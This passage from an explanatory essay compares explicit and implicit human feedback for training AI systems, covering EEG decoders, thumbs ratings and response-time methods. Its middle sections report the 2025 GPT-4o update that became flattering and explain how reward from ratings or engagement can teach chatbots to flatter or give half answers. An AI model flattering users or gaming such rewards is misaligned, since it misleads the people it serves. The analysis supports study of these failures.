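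These gains are modest but encouraging, because the conversations were ordinary and the program needed no separate labels. The main results compare each model only with itself before training, so they don't show how much of the gain came from what users wrote.

### Can the tests detect the improvement?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that feedback looked unhelpful in earlier work because language models are bad at judging the results. They planted errors, such as a reversed condition in a piece of code, in good answers to 500 difficult questions. Two models then tried to repair the answers, with or without simulated feedback explaining the fix. The larger model repaired 95.6 per cent with feedback and 86.3 per cent without. The smaller one repaired 77.9 per cent with feedback and 42.7 per cent without.

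The researchers then looked only at cases where the version with feedback had fixed the error and the other hadn't. For the larger model's repairs, the language model acting as judge chose the fixed answer just 54.6 per cent of the time. In similar cases from real conversations, it did so 34 per cent of the time. Such a test can therefore miss a real correction, although the lower rate isn't necessarily worse than guessing, since the judge could also call a tie. Style seems to have affected its choices.

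The evidence from real conversations is weaker than the evidence from planted errors. A language model judged whether each repair addressed the complaint, and on real complaints its judgments agreed with a human's only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The measure also favours repairs made with feedback, because a model given the complaint will naturally be better at addressing it. The researchers also didn't train a model on any of this data. Feedback can help repair one user's answer without teaching the chatbot to answer the next user better, as in the vegan pasta example.

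### Thumbs up, thumbs down

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. A press is explicit feedback, but only people who feel like pressing give it.

Suppose 10,000 people read an answer and 9,000 are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied readers press thumbs-up and 20% of the dissatisfied readers press thumbs-down, the developer receives 90 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down. The developer can still compare two answers if these rates are the same for both. But people may press more often for an answer that delights them than for one that is merely correct.

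In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published that May, the company explained that the update had combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

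Adding a reward based on users' thumbs ratings could put a flattering answer ahead of an honest one. Suppose the honest answer scores 1 point higher on the main reward and 3 points lower on the thumbs reward. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.2, the honest answer still leads by 0.4 points. At a weight of 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2.

OpenAI's account is good evidence that the company used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward in an update that turned out too flattering, but it doesn't establish that this data caused the flattery. The company changed several things at once and didn't report training the same model without the thumbs reward, which would be the obvious test. OpenAI itself described its explanation as an early assessment.

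The account explains more about why OpenAI didn't stop the release. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. A trial that measures whether users like a model can't show that they like it for the wrong reasons, and none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases was specifically for flattery.

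### Pleasing users and helping them

Rewarding a system for pleasing people introduces a systematic error if the goal is to help them. Suppose a chatbot can respond to a weak business plan with honest criticism or with praise, and praise gets twice as many thumbs-up. Collecting more ratings wouldn't correct the error. A user who invests her savings in the plan may discover the problem a year later, when she can no longer rate the response.

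Rewarding a system for being used has a similar flaw. If the developer counts messages as a sign of success, a chatbot learns to give half answers, because a complete answer may end the conversation while a partial one leads to more messages. Search engines have a milder version of this problem, because people choose results by their title and summary before they have seen the page. In the study by Joachims and colleagues, clicks agreed slightly better with judgements of the summaries than with judgements of the pages themselves.

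Users sometimes correct answers that were right, so corrections can mislead training even though a chatbot can't earn them with flattery. If a user insists that a true statement is false, and adding her objection to the request makes the model abandon the statement, the hindsight method will make that statement less likely next time. The filter used by Jin and colleagues would catch the mistake only if the reward model scored the original answer higher.

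## Is explicit or implicit feedback better?

Xu and colleagues tested this by asking workers on Mechanical Turk to watch an agent move through a maze and press one key for each correct move and another for each wrong one. The agent chose correctly 80 per cent of the time. The test had three versions, in which the agent moved every 1.5, 1 or 0.5 seconds, and it produced 281 responses.

The researchers then dropped everyone who had labelled fewer than half the moves, which removed a quarter of the workers at the slowest speed and 43 per cent at the fastest. The table compares the remaining workers with the average for twelve people whose brain signals were read by a decoder.

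| Source of the labels | Time per move | Correct moves recognised | Wrong moves recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key presses | 1.5 s | 74.1% | 53.4% |
| Key presses | 1.0 s | 69.8% | 52.6% |
| Key presses | 0.5 s | 56.4% | 21.6% |
| Brain signals | 1.5 s | 70% | 73% |

Xu and colleagues concluded that brain signals beat manual labels on accuracy, speed and comfort, but the signals were more accurate only at spotting mistakes. At the slowest speed, the workers labelling manually did slightly better on correct moves, and when 80 per cent of moves were correct, both kinds of label were right about 70 per cent of the time overall.

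The other two claims have less support. Key presses were faster than the decoder, taking about half a second or less on average, while the decoder needs 0.8 seconds of recording after each move. The workers rated their comfort at 5.4 out of 7 at the slowest speed and 3.9 at the fastest, but the paper gives no comfort ratings from people wearing electrode caps.

### Was the comparison fair?

The two groups were different people in different settings. The workers were anonymous and unsupervised, and many barely took part, while the other group wore electrodes in a laboratory.

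Xu and colleagues also seem to have counted missing answers as errors. At the fastest speed, the workers' two rates add up to 78 per cent. Pressing keys at random on every move would give a total of about 100 per cent, even if one key were pressed more often, so the workers would have done worse than chance if they had answered everything. If those who remained at the slowest speed answered three-quarters of the moves, spread evenly, they would have judged about 99 per cent of the correct moves they answered and 71 per cent of the wrong ones accurately, which is better overall than the decoder. A missing answer also does less harm than a wrong one, because methods such as TAMER learn nothing from it.

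Many presses were probably late reactions to the previous move. At half a second per move, the average press came only 177 milliseconds after a correct move and 203 after a wrong one. People usually need about 250 milliseconds to press a key when a light comes on, and longer if they have to judge something first. If every press were a perfect judgement that arrived one move late, the presses would match 80 per cent of the correct moves and only 20 per cent of the wrong ones. The second figure is close to the 21.6 per cent in the table.

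The decoder's threshold for reporting a mistake explains little of the gap. Raising it makes the decoder recognise more correct moves but catch fewer wrong ones. If the scores for correct and wrong moves follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that recognised 74 per cent of correct moves, as the workers did, would still catch 69 per cent of wrong ones.

Time pressure is a bigger problem for drawing conclusions about explicit feedback in general. Most of the workers said they would need 1.5 to 3 seconds per move, or longer, to label everything correctly. People who compare recorded clips, as Christiano and colleagues' contractors did, don't have to keep up with a moving agent. Decoding brain signals might not work with a faster agent either, because at half a second per move the decoder's 0.8-second recordings would overlap.

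The test shows that people who label a fast agent live, move by move, miss many of its mistakes. A decoder can use brain signals to label every move, even at a pace that many people find too fast for pressing keys. That is a good reason to consider brain signals for live training, but it doesn't show that they are more accurate than explicit feedback given without a time limit.

### Both signals from the same people

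A fairer test would collect both kinds of feedback from each person. *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016) did this with eleven people who taught a robot to dance. After each attempt, the robot asked whether it had danced correctly, so the researchers could compare people's spoken answers with how they had behaved while watching.

For most people, reactions and answers agreed. Those who smiled and nodded along usually answered yes, while those who frowned, shook their heads or looked down usually answered no. But three of the eleven stood still with the same expression throughout, even when they had noticed mistakes, and the researchers found it very hard to predict their answers. A system that relied on reactions would have learned almost nothing from these three, but asking them a simple question worked.

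Some participants also paid less attention to the robot after it had made a mistake. Others nodded at each correct movement after a correction, then stopped when the robot went wrong again. A missing nod could therefore mean disapproval, boredom or just that the person isn't very expressive. When trainers give feedback with buttons, not pressing one can be similarly ambiguous.

*REACT* (2024) provides two larger datasets in which people worked on a task with a robot, reacted naturally and also gave it explicit evaluations. Its analyses suggest that people's reactions may become more muted as they spend more time with the robot. A decoder trained on first meetings could then misinterpret these muted reactions as indifference. The paper recommends accounting for the history of the interaction, as COACH does for explicit feedback.

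The museum visitors who trained Mario agents in Li and colleagues' study also gave both signals, through key presses and facial expressions. But the face decoder was trained to predict the key presses, so its labels could at best match them. Testing whether facial expressions sometimes reveal a mistake that key presses don't would require a separate standard, such as the game's score.

Studies that favor implicit feedback don't always compare it with explicit feedback. Kim and colleagues used brain signals to train their robot arm partly because pressing buttons and making comparisons are mentally demanding. But they compared the brain signals only with rewards calculated by a program, so their results don't show how much better or worse the arm would have done with a person pressing buttons.

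### How many weak labels equal one good one?

Cui and colleagues expected implicit feedback to be less informative than explicit feedback over the same amount of time, but worth having because it costs the person nothing. Information theory gives a way to compare the two. If good and bad moves are equally common and errors are random, a yes-or-no label with error rate e carries

1 + e × log₂ e + (1 − e) × log₂(1 − e) bits

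Xu and colleagues' decoder has an average error rate of about 28 per cent. A label with that error rate carries 0.14 bits of information, compared with 0.53 bits for a label with a 10 per cent error rate, so roughly four of the noisier labels provide as much information as one of the more accurate ones. If only a fifth of the moves are mistakes, both kinds of label carry less information, but the ratio is still about four to one.

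The ratio depends on how accurate the explicit labels are. If the researchers who compared summaries were wrong 16 per cent of the time, which is consistent with their agreement rate, it would take only about two and a half brain-signal labels to match one of theirs.

At 0.14 bits each, the 506 labels that Xu and colleagues collected from the average person carry about 73 bits. A person who compared clips with a 10 per cent error rate could provide as much information in 138 choices. At four seconds each, these would take about nine minutes instead of 13, so the cap saves no time for someone who sits down specifically to train an agent. The two kinds of feedback aren't equally useful for every purpose, though, because a brain-signal label applies to one move while a choice between clips covers many.

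The case for implicit feedback is strongest when the person would have watched the agent anyway. The extra labels then take none of her time, so a system can collect ten weak labels in place of one good one. This argument applies better to a camera already in the room than to an EEG cap, which someone has to fit.

#### When more labels don't help

As with the trainer who dislikes detours, extra labels don't help if the errors are systematic. Suppose a fifth of the maze agent's moves are bumps into a wall, which observers barely react to. If the decoder mislabels 70 per cent of the bumps and 17.5 per cent of the other moves, its overall error rate is still 28 per cent. But a majority vote over 101 labels for each move would almost always be wrong about the bumps. One accurate explicit label for a bump would be more useful than all 101 labels from the decoder.

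Explicit labels can have the same problem. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer questions about values without a settled opinion, or make one up from cues in the question. In two collections of human feedback, they found that inconsistency leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifted average ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale.

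The shift in ratings doesn't prove a systematic error. If two-thirds of annotators rate an answer 20 and the rest pick numbers at random, the average is 30, and removing the random ratings lowers it by 10 points. The direction of the inconsistency is better evidence. Either way, a deliberate answer doesn't guarantee that the person has a stable preference for the agent to learn.

### Effort, privacy and other practical differences

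Accuracy is only one consideration when choosing a kind of feedback. Traces of use, such as clicks and follow-up messages, need a separate column from bodily reactions because the two differ in almost every row.

| | Explicit feedback | Faces and brain signals | Traces of ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | A judgement for every label | None beyond watching, once the decoder works | None |
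| Delay | About half a second for a key press, several seconds for a comparison | Under a second for brain signals, variable for faces | From seconds to days |
| Coverage | Whatever people have the time and inclination to judge | Everything they watch, though some people hardly react | Many users, but only the results they saw |
| Typical errors | Slips, shared biases and unsettled opinions | Misread signals and reactions to something else | Habit, trust in the first result and actions with several possible meanings |
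| Equipment | A keyboard or screen | A camera or electrodes, and a trained decoder | A record of what users do |
| Privacy and consent | People choose what to reveal | Recordings can reveal more than an opinion of the agent | People may not know that anyone is learning from their actions |
| Ease of gaming | Easy, by giving false answers | Easy with a face, hard with an ErrP | Easy, with false clicks or messages |

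The conflict between natural reactions and informed consent is harder to avoid outside the laboratory. Cui and colleagues could keep the purpose of their study vague and debrief people after the session. But if a household robot learned from its owner every day, she would know from the second day on that it was learning from her reactions.

### Combining the two

A system could use both kinds of feedback, using reactions to decide which moves to ask about. Suppose an agent makes 20 mistakes in 100 moves and the decoder performs at Xu and colleagues' average rates. It would flag about 15 of the mistakes and 24 correct moves. A person who checked only those 39 moves would find three-quarters of the mistakes by answering 39 questions instead of 100. The decoder would miss the other five mistakes, so it would help to ask about a few unflagged moves as well.

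Another approach is to record how long a person takes to choose between two options. The choice is explicit feedback, while the time taken is implicit feedback that can be recorded without electrodes or a camera. People tend to choose quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the two are close.

#### What a fast choice reveals

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), by Shen Li and colleagues, gives the example of an online shop that shows people one product at a time. Most people skip almost everything, so their choices don't show whether they mildly dislike a product or hate it, but a quick skip suggests that they hate it.

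To turn times into numbers, the method uses the *drift-diffusion model* from psychology. In this model, a person gathers evidence while she compares two options. The evidence moves toward the better option at an average speed v, the difference in value, but it also wobbles at random. When it reaches a threshold a in either direction, she chooses. The wobble sometimes carries it to the wrong side, which is how the model explains mistakes. The chance that she picks the better option is

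1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a rationality coefficient of 2a, so a person with a higher threshold is more careful. The model also predicts her average decision time:

(a/v) × tanh(av)

Here tanh(av) is the chance of picking the better option minus the chance of picking the worse one. Dividing tanh(av) by the average time gives v/a, so a program can estimate the difference in value, up to a constant factor, from two averages.

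The table sets a to 1. The last column, derived from the model, shows how many untimed choices would estimate v as precisely as one timed choice.

| Difference in value | Chance of picking the better option | Average decision time | Untimed choices per timed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 34 |

Suppose the cleaning robot's owner compares two pairs of clips 20 times each and picks the better clip every time. Her choices look the same for both pairs. But if she takes 0.48 units of time on average for the first pair and 0.25 for the second, the estimated differences are about 2.1 (1/0.48) and 4 (1/0.25). Her response times therefore help show how strong her preferences are, which otherwise could be estimated only from her mistakes.

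Response times add little when options are close in value, because people then make enough mistakes for their choices to be informative. Shen Li and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They also fitted the drift-diffusion model to three existing datasets of people's choices and response times, then simulated each person answering new questions within a fixed time. A program that used both signals identified the person's favourite option more reliably than one that used choices alone. But the simulated people followed the model exactly, which real people may not.

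#### One answer per question

Averages need repeated answers, and in most collections of chatbot feedback each pair gets only one or a few. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, train a model to predict the average time for any pair instead. The danger is that errors in this model carry over to the reward. To prevent this, their loss for each answer is

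(Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)²

Y is the person's choice, coded as 1 or −1, T is the time they took, t is the predicted time, r₀ is a rough first estimate of the difference in reward, and r is the new estimate.

Suppose the true difference is 2, so the average time is 0.48 and the average of Y is 0.96. If the predicted time is 10 per cent too high, dividing 0.96 by it gives about 1.82, an error of 9 per cent. With the extra term and the same predicted time, a first estimate that is 10 per cent too low gives about 1.98, an error of 1 per cent. The two mistakes partly cancel because the term compares the predicted time with the actual one.

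In tests with simulated rewards and with about 500,000 generated images, this method learned the reward more accurately than one that used only choices. Here too, the choices and response times came from a simulation of the model that the method assumes, so the tests show that the mathematics works but not that real response times are good enough.

#### People who want different things

Response times could also help when labellers disagree. Suppose 80 per cent of people slightly prefer answer A, by 0.5, and 20 per cent strongly prefer answer B, by 3. On average, B is better by 0.2. But with a threshold of 1, people choose A about 59 per cent of the time, so a reward model trained only on their choices ranks A higher.

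Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, weight each choice by how quickly it was made. With a threshold of 1, a choice made in 0.25 units of time has a weight of 3, one made in 0.5 has a weight of 1, and one made in 2 has almost no weight. They proved that the weighted average of the choices equals the average preference, even if each person answers only once and anonymously. On a real dataset of choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, their method did as well as a version that was given the threshold in advance. The method that used only choices stopped improving before it reached the right answer.

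*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies models that adapt to a new kind of person from a few examples of her choices. It proves that choices alone aren't always enough for this, and that adding response times solves the problem if people follow the drift-diffusion model.

An average may not be the right goal, since it lets a few people with strong preferences outweigh many with mild ones. The method also assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so someone who is merely hasty appears to have strong preferences, and her choices get extra weight.

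#### Response times from real annotators

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) relies on the weaker assumption that each person answers faster when their preference is stronger. The method ranks each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest, then trains the reward model to predict larger reward differences for the faster ones. Suppose Ana takes one second on an easy pair and two on a hard one, while Ben takes three and five. Ben's three-second choice still counts as a strong preference, because the method compares it only with his other choices.

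With simulated response times, the method matched Bradley-Terry using 61 to 83 per cent as much data. It failed with real response times from MultiPref, a collection of chatbot comparisons from 227 crowdworkers, where Kaufmann and colleagues found that response times were not a useful guide to the strength of a preference. Using agreement among the four people who had judged each pair instead raised the reward model's accuracy on a separate test by 3 percentage points. Asking people whether their preference was slight or clear raised it by only 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance.

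The crowdworkers also had to grade the strength of each preference, rate several qualities and justify their choices, so the recorded times covered much more than the decision. A simpler form might give better results, but reading time would still be a problem for chatbots, because a person can strongly prefer one of two long answers and still need a minute to read them.

Distraction adds another error, as Shen Li and colleagues acknowledge for crowdsourced work. A worker who stops to check her phone seems to have a weak preference. Carelessness is worse, because a worker who clicks immediately without reading seems to have a strong one. Ranking each worker's response times separately doesn't help if a worker skips the reading only when answers are long, because those careless clicks would be among her fastest.
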